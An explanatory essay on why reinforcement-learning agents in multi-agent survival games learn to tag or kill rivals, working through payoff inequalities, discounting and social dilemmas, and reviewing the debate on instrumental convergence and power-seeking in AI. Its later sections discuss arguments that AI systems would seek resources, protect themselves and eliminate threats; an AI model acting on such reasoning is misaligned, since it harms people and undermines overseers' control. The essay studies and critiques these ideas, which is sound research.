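# Why eliminating rivals pays in survival games: instrumental logic and aggressive disposition

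## Survival games and the possible explanations of a kill

In a survival game, players in a simulated world must gather resources or avoid damage to stay in play, and they can remove one another. Researchers use these games to study how artificial players learn to behave around each other. One of the simplest is Gathering, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two players share a small grid where a few apples grow. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues call them Red and Blue in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), a plain-language account of the same work. A player scores 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player for a set time.

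Suppose Blue is facing the spot where the next apple will appear, and Red approaches from the south. Blue turns, fires twice, and Red vanishes. The apple grows back and Blue eats it. Neither player receives any reward for the hit, and nobody programmed Blue to shoot.

### How an agent learns to fire

Red and Blue are agents, programs that receive an observation, choose an action and then receive a number, the reward. An agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In Gathering, an agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and has eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. Its policy uses a small neural network that takes in the view and estimates, for each action, how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action and afterward plays as well as it has learned to. The agent takes the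 action with the highest estimate, apart from some deliberate randomness during training.

The sum that these numbers estimate is the return: all the rewards still to come in the episode (one run of the game, here 1,000 steps), with later rewards counting for less. With r₀ for the next reward, r₁ for the one after it and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the size of the effect: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. At 100 steps it is down to about 0.37. An agent with γ at 0 is what Murphy calls myopic, since only the very next reward counts. Such an agent could never come to value the beam in Gathering, because a hit earns nothing at the moment it lands. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by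 default, which leaves room for an action whose benefit comes a few dozen steps later.

Training is trial and error. At the start the network's estimates mean nothing and the agent acts at random. As it gathers experience, the learning rule corrects each estimate towards what followed:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

Here α is a small step size. Some invented numbers show how an unrewarded action can gain value under this rule. Let α be 0.1, and let Blue's current estimate for firing be 2.0. Blue fires, removes Red and gets a reward of 0. With Red gone, Blue's best action has an estimate of 3.0, because Blue collected more apples when it was alone in earlier episodes. The bracket equals 0 + 0.99 × 3.0 − 2.0 = 0.97, so the estimate for firing rises from 2.0 to about 2.1. After enough repetitions, the estimate for firing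 includes the value of the apples Blue collects afterward. If Red's absence had made no difference to Blue's harvest, the same rule would have valued firing as a wasted turn.

The network computes all its estimates from shared weights rather than storing one number per situation in a table, so a correction for one situation also shifts the estimates for situations that look similar. Once training stops, the estimates no longer change. The network's estimate for attacking can therefore differ from the actual benefit of an attack when the game changes.

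Gathering is a multi-agent game because both players learn at once. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form. At each step, every agent gets its own observation and picks an action, the world changes depending on all the actions together, and every agent gets its own reward. For Blue's learning rule, Red is part of the world that keeps changing as Red learns. Blue and Red have separate networks, but many other experiments use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. Under self-play, an agent that gets better at attacking soon faces opponents that attack just as well, so the danger it faces grows with its skill.

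Elimination means removing another agent from play. In some games, such as Gathering, the removal lasts a fixed time, and researchers call it a tag. A permanent removal is a kill. Most of what follows applies to both.

### Four explanations

The elimination may have had instrumental value, meaning that it helped the agent get some other reward. For example, Blue tags Red and eats the apples that Red would have eaten. In *Gather*, a game in the open-source library MAgent2, a kill could lead to reward only in this way. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, up to 495 agents share a map with a finite stock of food. An agent can kill another with a single attack, which carries a penalty of 0.1 and earns no reward. The page warns that when food runs short, agents "may attack each other to try to monopolize the food". The game is derived from one in Zheng, Yang and colleagues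 (2017). Their paper, *MAgent*, presented it as a dilemma between eating now and killing the competition first.

**A kill bonus.** The designers may have paid for the elimination itself: an agent shoots an opponent and 5 points arrive. That is the rule in the Farama Foundation's *Battle*, a game from the same library in which two armies of 81 agents meet. The bonus is no relic of early work, either. *SCoUT* (2026), a recent paper on communication between agents, still trains in Battle with a kill reward of 5. Side by side, the two sets of default rewards look like this:

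| Event | Gather | Battle |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Making an attack | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Hitting food | +0.5 | no food in the game |
| Eating food | +5 | no food in the game |
| Hitting an opponent | 0 | +0.2 |
| Killing an opponent | 0 | +5 |
| Dying | −1 | −0.1 |

In Battle, hitting an opponent earns a net reward of 0.1 even if the opponent survives. In Gather, the same hit causes an immediate loss that only later food can offset.

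An agent may attack out of **indifference**, firing at whoever is in range because training never removed the habit. Training works on differences in return, so if firing and holding still earn the same return, it favours neither. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) notes that several actions can tie for the highest value and that a game can have more than one optimal policy. One of those policies may include many pointless shots while another includes none. What an agent does in a tie depends on the training method. The algorithm in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) gives actions of similar quality nearly equal probability and pushes clearly worse ones close to zero. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a method for training language models that compares several attempts at one task and leaves the policy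 unchanged if they all earn the same reward.

How much an attack sets the attacker back depends on the details of the game. In Gathering, firing the beam uses up a turn that could have gone into a step towards an apple, and in Gather an attack reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so training at least slightly discourages useless attacks. In *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), agents live on a large map, need food and water, and earn 1 for every time step they stay alive. Each step allows one movement and one attack, so attacking never uses up a move. The movement options include a "pass", but the attack options are only melee, ranged and mage. Going by that list, an agent can spare a neighbour only by choosing an attack that does not reach. Training also includes an entropy bonus, which favours policies whose choices stay varied and would tend to preserve actions that neither help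 nor harm the agent. Still, indifference alone does not explain the fighting in that game well, because every point of damage also transfers a point of food and a point of water from the victim to the attacker.

The agent may have a disposition to attack, a tendency that persists when attacking no longer brings it any reward. For example, Blue, trained where apples were scarce, keeps tagging Red in an orchard with more apples than the two of them could eat. An indifferent policy attacks about as often as it takes any other action that makes no difference to its reward, whereas an agent with a disposition to attack chooses attacks over actions that are just as good or better.

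Such a tendency can arise from ordinary training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent that has settled on one way of playing keeps seeing the same few sequences of events. Accidental links between its observations and its rewards then look reliable, and the agent learns simple habits that fit its usual course but may fail when a change in the environment forces it off that course. The argument is about habits in general, but it could apply to combat. If a rival in view nearly always meant a shortage of apples during training, the network could learn to respond to the rival alone, whether or not apples were scarce.

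An instrumental explanation of how the attacking began can be compatible with an aggressive disposition. Blue may have learned to fire because firing benefited it, and may now fire whether or not it does. The dispute is over what the trained policy responds to. The instrumental explanation accounts for both the current policy and its history if Blue's shots depend on the shortage of apples, but only for the history if they depend only on the sight of Red.

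### Why one recording cannot decide

If we had only a short video of the scene with Red and Blue, we would see Blue turn, fire, and eat the apple. Eating the apple would not distinguish the instrumental explanation from the others, because with the apple there and no competitor left, an agent that fired for a bonus or out of habit would have eaten it too.

The most obvious gap is that rewards do not appear on the screen. In both a fight over food in Gather and a fight in Battle, one agent can close in on another and strike it, but the kill lowers the attacker's reward in one game and adds 5 to it in the other. Anyone with the game's settings can check whether it has a kill bonus. Leibo and colleagues do this for Gathering when they write that competition over the apples is the only potential motivation for tagging. This is correct about the rules and rules out a kill bonus, but it does not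 show that a given shot served that competition, because a policy can also contain shots that serve no purpose.

Some shots may be accidental. During training, the agents in Gathering take some actions at random to explore, and the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10%. Even at 10%, an agent with eight possible actions fires at random on about one step in 80, or about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode. Most of those shots will miss, and a tag takes two hits, but a viewer who sees a single shot in a training clip can't tell whether it came from the policy or from random exploration.

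A longer recording helps rule out accident but does little to decide among the other explanations. If Blue fires at Red in 500 episodes out of 500, it isn't firing by accident. But all 500 took place under the conditions in which Blue was trained, where an agent that fires because apples are short behaves the same way as one that fires at any rival in view. Leibo and colleagues make a related point about cooperation, which in their view is a property of whole policies rather than single actions. The same seems true of an inclination to attack, which concerns what the agent would do across many situations, including some that never came up.

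Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make this exact. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention using causal models, which represent how one thing would change if another did. On this definition, an agent intends the outcomes of its policy that gave it reason to choose that policy. Saying that Blue tagged Red to get more apples is therefore a claim about what Blue's policy would have been if tagging brought no extra apples, a case that a video of the actual game doesn't show.

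More than one explanation often applies to the same kill. An attack in Neural MMO can bring the attacker food and water, remove a competitor for the next patch of forest and end the danger of being hit back, all without using up a move. In Battle, a kill earns the bonus of 5 and also makes the attacker safer, because there is one enemy fewer. To find out how much of the attacking each explanation accounts for, researchers have to change the rewards or the surroundings and see whether the attacks stop.

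## When killing a rival raises expected reward

An attack that earns no reward in itself raises the attacker's expected reward only if it increases later rewards by more than the attacker expects to lose by attacking. A short inequality expresses this condition for one agent deciding whether to attack one rival.

Let W1 be the agent's expected return from here on if it leaves the rival alive, and W0 its expected return once the rival is gone. L is the loot, the value of whatever passes from the dead rival to its killer. An attack kills the rival with probability p and gets the attacker killed with probability d, after which the attacker's return is zero. Otherwise nobody dies, and we assume for now that a failed attack changes nothing else, so the agent is back at W1. In every case it pays c, the time or energy that the attack uses up. The expected return from attacking is

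p(W0 + L) + d × 0 + (1 − p − d)W1 − c

Leaving the rival alone brings W1. Attacking is better when the line above exceeds W1, which simplifies to

p(W0 + L − W1) > dW1 + c

The left side is the improvement a kill would bring, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The right side is the future reward the agent would lose by dying, multiplied by the chance of dying, plus the cost.

Take W1 = 50, W0 = 80, L = 5, p = 0.6, d = 0.2 and c = 3. A kill would improve the agent's prospects by 80 + 5 − 50 = 35, and 0.6 × 35 = 21. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 50 + 3 = 13. The agent should attack, and doing so raises its expected return by 8, from 50 to 58. Small changes to the situation can reverse the answer:

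| Situation | Changed values | Left side | Right side | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | none | 21 | 13 | yes |
| Plenty of food | W0 = 55 | 6 | 13 | no |
| Dangerous opponent | d = 0.4 | 21 | 23 | no |
| Dangerous opponent, starving attacker | d = 0.4, W1 = 20 | 39 | 11 | yes |

With plenty of food, the rival's death adds only 5 to what the agent would have collected anyway. The tipping point is a W0 of about 67. The dangerous opponent fights well enough that every attack kills one of the two, and attacking stops raising expected reward once d passes 0.36. A starving attacker has little to lose by dying, so it can do best by attacking an opponent that a well-fed agent should leave alone. Abundant food can also change both sides of the inequality at once. If it raises W1 to 75 while W0 stays at 80, the left side is 6 and the right side is 18.

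In Gathering, a simple special case, a tagged player comes back after a while and there is no loot, so d and L are both zero and the condition reduces to p(W0 − W1) > c. The rival's absence is temporary too, so a hit is worth more the longer the rival is gone.

A trained agent compares its learned estimate for attacking with its estimate for the best alternative, which corresponds to W1. It never calculates p or d. The inequality describes what a well-trained policy would do, so it can serve as a benchmark. If an agent keeps attacking where the inequality doesn't hold, something other than the benefit of the kill must explain the attacks.

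The assumption that a failed attack changes nothing is often false, because the survivor may retaliate. In the starting case, one attack in five ends without a death. If that outcome left the agent with 10 instead of 50, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 40 = 8, which would exactly cancel the gain from attacking. W1 must also be the return from the best course that does not involve attacking *now*, and that course may include attacking later. When a rival is losing health and will be easier to kill in ten steps, the option to wait raises W1, so an immediate attack may not raise expected reward even though a later one will.

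### What the rival takes and what it contributes

The difference that the rival's absence makes has three parts:

W0 − W1 = freed resources + removed danger − lost benefits

In the starting case, the difference is 30. This might be 20 for the food the rival would have eaten, plus 15 for avoiding its attacks, minus 5 for the help it would have given. The split between food and safety depends partly on which we count first, because freed food is worth nothing to an agent that dies before eating it.

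How much a kill frees for the killer depends heavily on the number of competitors. Suppose n agents share a fixed supply equally and each expects a return of W1. When one dies, the others divide its share, and each survivor's return rises by W1/(n − 1). With two players, the killer's return doubles. With ten, it rises by a ninth, and the eight bystanders gain just as much as the killer without taking any risk. If we leave out loot, attack costs and everything else a rival does, the attack condition becomes

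p/(n − 1) > d

An agent that is three times as likely to kill as to be killed should therefore attack when there are two or three players. With four players, attacking makes no difference to its expected reward, and with more it lowers it. By this logic, agents on a *Gather* map with hundreds of others would have almost no reason to kill for a larger share of the common food supply. Killing can still raise an agent's reward there when the rival is about to eat food that the agent could reach next.

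The value of removed danger depends on whether the rival would have attacked. If it never would, the value is zero. If it probably would, W1 is lower, which raises the left side of the inequality and lowers the right. When both players face a rival that would probably attack, each may have reason to strike first.

A living rival can also be useful, as a trading partner or as a second target for some stronger enemy. Suppose its help in the starting case were worth 25 instead of 5. W0 − W1 would fall from 30 to 10 and the left side to 0.6 × 15 = 9, below the 13 needed. If the help were worth more than 40, even a free and certain kill would leave the agent worse off, loot included. The rules of Gathering fix this term at zero, since a player can move, eat and fire but has no way to help the other. Some of the fighting in such games may come from that design choice, which leaves the agents with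 no use for a living neighbour. (A kill bonus pushes in the same direction, and in the formula it simply adds to L.)

### From one reward to many goals

The inequality takes the agent's reward as given. Instrumental convergence is the much broader claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These drives include protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

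The term "instrumental convergence" comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word for this because it suggests a felt urge. For example, filing a tax return helps people with many different goals stay out of trouble, but nobody would normally call it a drive.

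Bostrom brings up killing rivals as a consequence of his argument about an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. In many situations, he argues, such an agent would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and "if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". These correspond to the freed resources and removed danger described above. But the case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for an agent without serious rivals. Bostrom adds that an agent competing with others of similar power may find further resources not worth pursuing, and that the possible presence of powerful others complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. Most survival games put agents of roughly equal strength on one map, so this qualification applies to them more directly than his main argument does.

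### The theorem on keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea using a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A single agent follows an optimal policy, one that no other policy can beat. The paper varies what the agent is rewarded for while keeping the rest of this world fixed.

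A toy case shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it stays at A forever. If it goes right, it can choose to stay at either B or C. Only the long-run reward counts, and the three places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Of the six possible assignments, left is best in the two that give A the 3, and right is best in the other four. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns each assignment that favours left into one that favours right. The two assignments that give C the 3 also favour right, and the swap doesn't pair them with any that favour left.

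Turner and colleagues prove a general version. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments. This holds at every discount factor, but it requires an exact symmetry that many environments lack. Their main theorem covers more environments but applies only to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. It shows that such agents tend to end up in larger sets of possible final states or cycles.

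Death is a single state with no way out, so these agents avoid it under most reward functions. In the paper's Pac-Man example, if we keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the score with other reward functions, staying alive is still the better choice under most of them, even though most look nothing like the original score.

The paper also defines power, as the average return that an optimal agent could get from a state across a range of reward functions:

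POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best achievable return from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

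The theorem does not show that killing rivals is useful for most goals, even though a dead rival cannot get in the way, because its model contains only one agent. We can still include a rival whose policy is fixed, such as a ghost in Pac-Man, by making whether it is alive part of the state. But killing it is then an irreversible action, and irreversible actions close off options. Turner and colleagues similarly note that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase in a room, because breaking it strictly reduces the available options.

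A harmless rival is like the vase. While the rival is alive, the agent can still kill it later, but once it is dead, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it is alive. If the mathematics favours either choice, it favours waiting. That can change if the rival is able to kill the agent or keep it out of part of the map, because leaving the rival alive then also closes off options.

Rivals that learn fit the theorem's assumptions less well, because the probabilities of an action's outcomes change as they learn. Turner and colleagues' result also holds only for "most" ways of reassigning rewards, many of which would reward an agent for standing in some arbitrary corner. A survival game has one reward function, such as apples eaten or steps survived, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that function is in the majority.

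A single agent's optimal action can also be one that leads to less power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 work that extends the same theory, gives a small environment where one move leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3. The move that leads to more power has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, while the other has a 2/3 probability. Seeking power is a detour in that environment, much as hunting a rival for control of the whole map would be a detour for an agent that already has enough food beside it.

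Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies that weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that their theory does not yet establish whether, or under what conditions, an agent that seeks power usually leaves others with less of it.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

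Gallow criticises the thesis itself in *Instrumental Divergence*, objecting to Bostrom's move from "this would help the agent" to "the agent will probably pursue this". Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things and the attempt might well fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up, the chance of success and the alternatives.

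The attack condition has the same structure. The agent gains from a successful kill whenever W0 + L exceeds W1, which is true in all four rows of the table above, but attempting the kill is worthwhile in only two of them. That the agent would be better off without its rival shows only that the bracket on the left is positive, and whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on p, d and c.

Gallow considers the reply that a superintelligent agent could get most things with little downside. He answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so the reply assumes something about what the agent wants. This answer is weaker in a survival game, because the designers set the reward and the main downsides follow from the rules. Greater skill raises p and lowers d against a given opponent, but under self-play the opponents also improve, so skill alone need not reduce the downsides of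 attacking.

His formal argument assumes no knowledge of an agent's desires. He treats them as a random draw from all possible desires and asks which choices they would make rational. In any one-off decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts, including killing and sparing. He does find some biases, including one towards keeping one's present desires, at least in many simple decisions, and another towards acts that leave less to chance.

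There is also a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait for a later one, and the game ends when it takes a prize. Today's prize has an even chance of beating any particular later prize but is unlikely to beat all of them, so waiting is better for most desires the agent could have.

Gallow argues that none of this shows a bias towards elimination. A plan to eliminate others may leave a lot to chance, because its outcome may depend on how they respond. Other deliberating agents also tend to force more decisions on an agent, so removing them could leave it with fewer choices. A bias towards more potential choices does not even always favour survival. In Russian roulette, it favours pulling the trigger if the safe option ends the game and each round the player survives brings another choice.

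These results count against treating elimination as a means to almost any end. They don't affect the attack condition, because a survival game's settings specify the agent's reward, so nobody has to guess it at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly divides Bostrom's thesis into a claim about what would help achieve an agent's goals and a claim about what agents will pursue, though for a different reason. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

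Thorstad objects to the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity, and his objection is weaker when applied to a survival game. The agent in such a game maximises a single number, its return. Unless the designers penalise killing or reward the agent for another player's welfare, nothing in the return restrains the agent as the scruples Thorstad describes would, and training will favour a kill that raises the return. Gallow's objection about drawbacks and risks still applies in full.

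Thorstad also points out that a reason to seek some power is not yet a reason to seek total power. Similarly, whether one worthwhile kill in a game leads to another depends on the rules, because each death changes W0 and W1 for the next decision. If the survivors now have more food than they can eat, killing no longer raises expected reward. But with the fixed supply described earlier, each further kill raises it by more than the last.

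In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. He replaces the Markov decision process with finite decision trees and lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way, as long as it maximises expected utility. He objects, among other things, that the earlier theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, which is too narrow for a claim about goals in general. The assumption fits survival games, however, because agents in these games learn to maximise a discounted sum of rewards.

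Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in his framework, but that this often predicts little. No convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options, and when two options are unranked, we can't predict which the agent will choose without knowing its final goals. Killing a neighbour that both eats the agent's food and keeps a stronger enemy busy could easily be such a case, because it makes some futures possible and rules out others. Tarsney expects power's status as a convergent goal to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The closest equivalent in a survival game is the last fight between two players, where the winner gets the whole map.

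### Which games make elimination convergent

To test the thesis on a particular game, we can keep the rules fixed, vary the reward and see how often the attack condition holds. Suppose two agents share a map and each must eat to stay in play. The first agent might earn its reward for apples, for distance walked or for time spent beside a lake. If there is food for only one, the first agent will probably starve before earning much under any of these rewards while the other is alive. W0 is therefore far above W1 in all three versions, and killing the other agent is a convergent means as long as the attack takes little enough effort and is safe enough.

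If the food doubles, the walker and the lake-sitter no longer gain anything from the kill, and only the apple collector might still want the other agent's share. If the other agent is armed and likely to attack, all three again have a reason to remove it, but d has also risen, so that reason may not be enough to act on. An agent that earns its reward by trading with its neighbour would lose that income by killing it, unless it expected to starve or be killed first.

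Whether eliminating rivals is a convergent instrumental goal therefore depends on the game's rules. Elimination helps an agent earn many different rewards when staying in play depends on something the rival consumes or threatens, the attacker risks little, and the rival is not more useful alive. Many survival games meet several of these conditions by design. In Gathering, a player cannot die or help its opponent, and firing takes one turn, so whether a shot increases a player's reward depends almost entirely on how many extra apples it can eat while the other player is out of the game.

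## Removing a competitor for scarce resources

Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to grow back in Gathering and how long a tagged player stays out of the game. These settings determine how many extra apples a tag is worth. The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination, then measured how often the agents fired while both players were on the map.

Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or tagged rivals stayed out of the game longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it. The shots are therefore unlikely to be left over from random exploration, because training would not be expected to make a useless action more frequent. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict-cost", which fits its effect on the victim, but a longer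 removal benefits the shooter.

The experiment changes only the incentive, so it is good evidence that scarcity during training causes more firing. But each network trained in only one setting, so the comparison does not show whether a network trained in scarcity would stop firing if apples suddenly became plentiful.

Researchers still use Gathering, though not always with the same scarcity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the players' policies, the map has about 120 places for apples and each refills after 25 steps, which supplies up to 4.8 apples per step. A player can eat at most one apple per step, so four players could never exhaust the supply, and tagging a rival would gain the shooter very few extra apples.

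### Greed and fear in the payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues also estimated what frequent tagging earns against different opponents. They took one set of policies from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, where agents had learned to tag little, and another from environments with scarce apples and long removals. They matched policies from the two sets for an episode at a time and repeated this until the average returns settled. For each combination of settings, this gives four averages, shown here from one player's side:

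| | Opponent tags little | Opponent tags often |
|---|---|---|
| **Player tags little** | R | S |
| **Player tags often** | T | P |

The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect and S the sucker's payoff. A game counts as a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and at least one of the "greed" and "fear" conditions holds. Greed means that T exceeds R, so tagging often is better against a peaceful opponent. Fear means that P exceeds S, so tagging often is better against an opponent that also tags often.

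In the paper's standard example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, R is 3, S is 0, T is 4 and P is 1. A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of 3. Players have two motives to defect, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). Only greed applies in Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), and only fear applies in Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1).

Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear as motives. Greed arises because a player that removes a peaceful rival has the apples to itself for a while. When two players both tag often, they tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a player that never fires back gets none. "Fear" is the difference between these two average harvests, and an agent can learn to act on it without predicting an attack.

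The two sets of policies may differ in more than tagging. An agent trained with plentiful apples may also have learned a harvesting route that works badly when apples are scarce, which would reduce R and S for reasons unrelated to the beam. The matrix therefore compares whole policies, and the value of tagging is only part of the difference.

### Why patient agents tag more

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves. Agents with a higher discount factor tagged more. The researchers think this is because tagging brings only a delayed reward.

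A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose aiming takes k steps, during which the agent gives up an income of a apples per step. A successful tag then adds e apples per step for N steps. With discount factor γ, the income given up is worth

a × (1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) = a(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

and the extra apples, which start k steps later, are worth

γ^k × e(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

Both have the same denominator, so tagging raises the agent's return when

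γ^k × e(1 − γ^N) > a(1 − γ^k)

If a and e are both 0.2, the agent collects one apple every five steps and would collect twice as many alone. Aiming takes 5 steps and the rival stays away for 25, so without discounting, the agent would give up 1 apple to gain 5.

| Discount factor | Value of apples given up | Value of apples gained | Does tagging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.23 | yes |
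| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.10 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no |

Removing the competitor is worthwhile only when the discount factor is above about 0.87. At 0.8, an apple that arrives after 20 steps is worth about a hundredth of one eaten now, so most of the time the agent would have alone is worth almost nothing to it.

The same inequality also explains why even the most patient agents in Leibo and colleagues' experiments did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful. At a discount factor of 0.99, tagging is no longer worthwhile once e falls below about 23% of a. With that many apples, e is close to zero because an agent already eats as fast as it can move.

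Scarcity can also reduce how much an agent loses by attacking. While Blue waits at an empty spot for the next apple to appear, it gives up almost nothing by aiming, so even an impatient agent could gain from that shot.

If a tag succeeds only with probability p, the expected gain is multiplied by p, and at 0.99 the attempt is no longer worthwhile when p falls below about 0.23. This may be why agents that learned from a larger store of past experience tagged less. Leibo and colleagues explain that extra experience helps an agent more with evading the beam than with aiming it.

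Removal time also matters. With N = 5 instead of 25, the patient agent would give up 0.98 to gain 0.93. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a zap only moves its target to a random starting location, so the target returns to play immediately. In CleanUp, where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, the number of zaps tended to fall during training under every algorithm and settled at 50 to 100 per episode. The decline fits the calculation but can't be attributed to removal time alone, because a zap may also interrupt an agent whose cleaning benefits the shooter.

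Discounting has a similar effect on behaviour that harms nobody. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), trained agents remove one kind of plant in summer and spread the seeds of another in winter, which takes effort now and brings food later. Agents with low discount factors fail to learn this. Patience therefore affects whether an agent learns any investment of this kind, so frequent tagging by patient agents needs no separate explanation.

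### Twelve agents and a stock that can run out

In Gathering, an apple grows back after a fixed time, no matter how few are left. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which overharvesting destroys the supply. Twelve agents share a map, and an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many others remain within two squares. The chance is 10% per step with more than four apples nearby, 1% with one or two, and zero until the next episode with none. A single hit from a beam five squares wide removes an agent for 25 steps, and neither the shooter nor the target receives any reward or penalty for the hit.

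A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. Twelve agents learning together went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

During the naivety phase, which lasted for about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and ate whatever apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. Tagging brought no benefit, so the agents quickly learned not to do it.

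Then the agents became too good at harvesting. At the worst point of the tragedy phase, they stripped the map so fast that after about 500 steps of an episode, no apples were left and none could grow. The group was then collecting less than half as many apples as it had at the start of training, when its members acted at random.

The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging another agent left more for themselves to eat. As training continued, they tagged one another even when apples were increasingly plentiful. With more agents out of play at any moment, the apples had time to grow back and lasted through the whole episode. The total harvest rose slightly above its original level, even though fewer agents were collecting it.

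To test whether the tagging contributed to this, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam. The agents learned final policies that were much less sustainable, and often used up the apples before the episode ended.

The early decline in tagging supports the instrumental explanation. The rules and rewards stayed the same, yet the agents stopped using the beam when it brought them nothing and resumed once apples became scarce. An urge to attack that was there from the start would not predict this pattern.

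The later spread of tagging to times of abundance is harder to interpret. It could still be instrumental, because apples left on the map help new ones grow, and waiting to tag a rival until only a few apples are left is too late. But a network that had learned to tag in scarcity could also have started tagging in situations that looked similar. The harvest was rising during this period, which fits the instrumental reading, but it could have risen even if some of the tags were useless.

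*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) reproduced only part of this history, using a version of the game, now known as Harvest, with ten agents that learned independently. Averaged over ten runs, the return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The average step at which agents collected their apples fell from about 480 to about 260 because they were emptying the map earlier in each episode. Wu reports no recovery, although training ran past 5,000 episodes, more than three times as long as the original agents took to start recovering.

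Wu's agents could see only five squares in each direction, while Perolat and colleagues' agents could see 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. A shorter view may make it harder to learn whom to tag and when, but the two experiments differ in other ways, so the cause of the different results remains uncertain. Still, giving self-interested agents a beam does not reliably produce the recovery.

Removing competitors wasn't the best available solution in Wu's version either. Wu trained other groups with an extra reward based on each agent's reputation, which fell if the agent took the last apples or fired at an agent in good standing. These groups reached returns above 110 with fewer agents out of play. Because their rewards were different, their results don't show that the original agents could have learned the same restraint.

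### How bystanders dilute the gain

When the apple stock recovers, every agent benefits, including those that never fire. This shared benefit can't by itself explain why any one agent would spend time aiming, since no agent was rewarded for what the others ate.

With many players, even the food that the missing rival would have eaten is a weak incentive. When n agents share a supply equally, the bystanders gain as much from a removal as the attacker does. With a flow of F apples per step, each survivor gains

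F/(n − 1) − F/n = F/(n(n − 1))

If players share a resource flow F equally, an attacker who eliminates the only other player gains F/2. With twelve players, eliminating one gains the attacker F/132, and the ten bystanders receive ten elevenths of the freed share.

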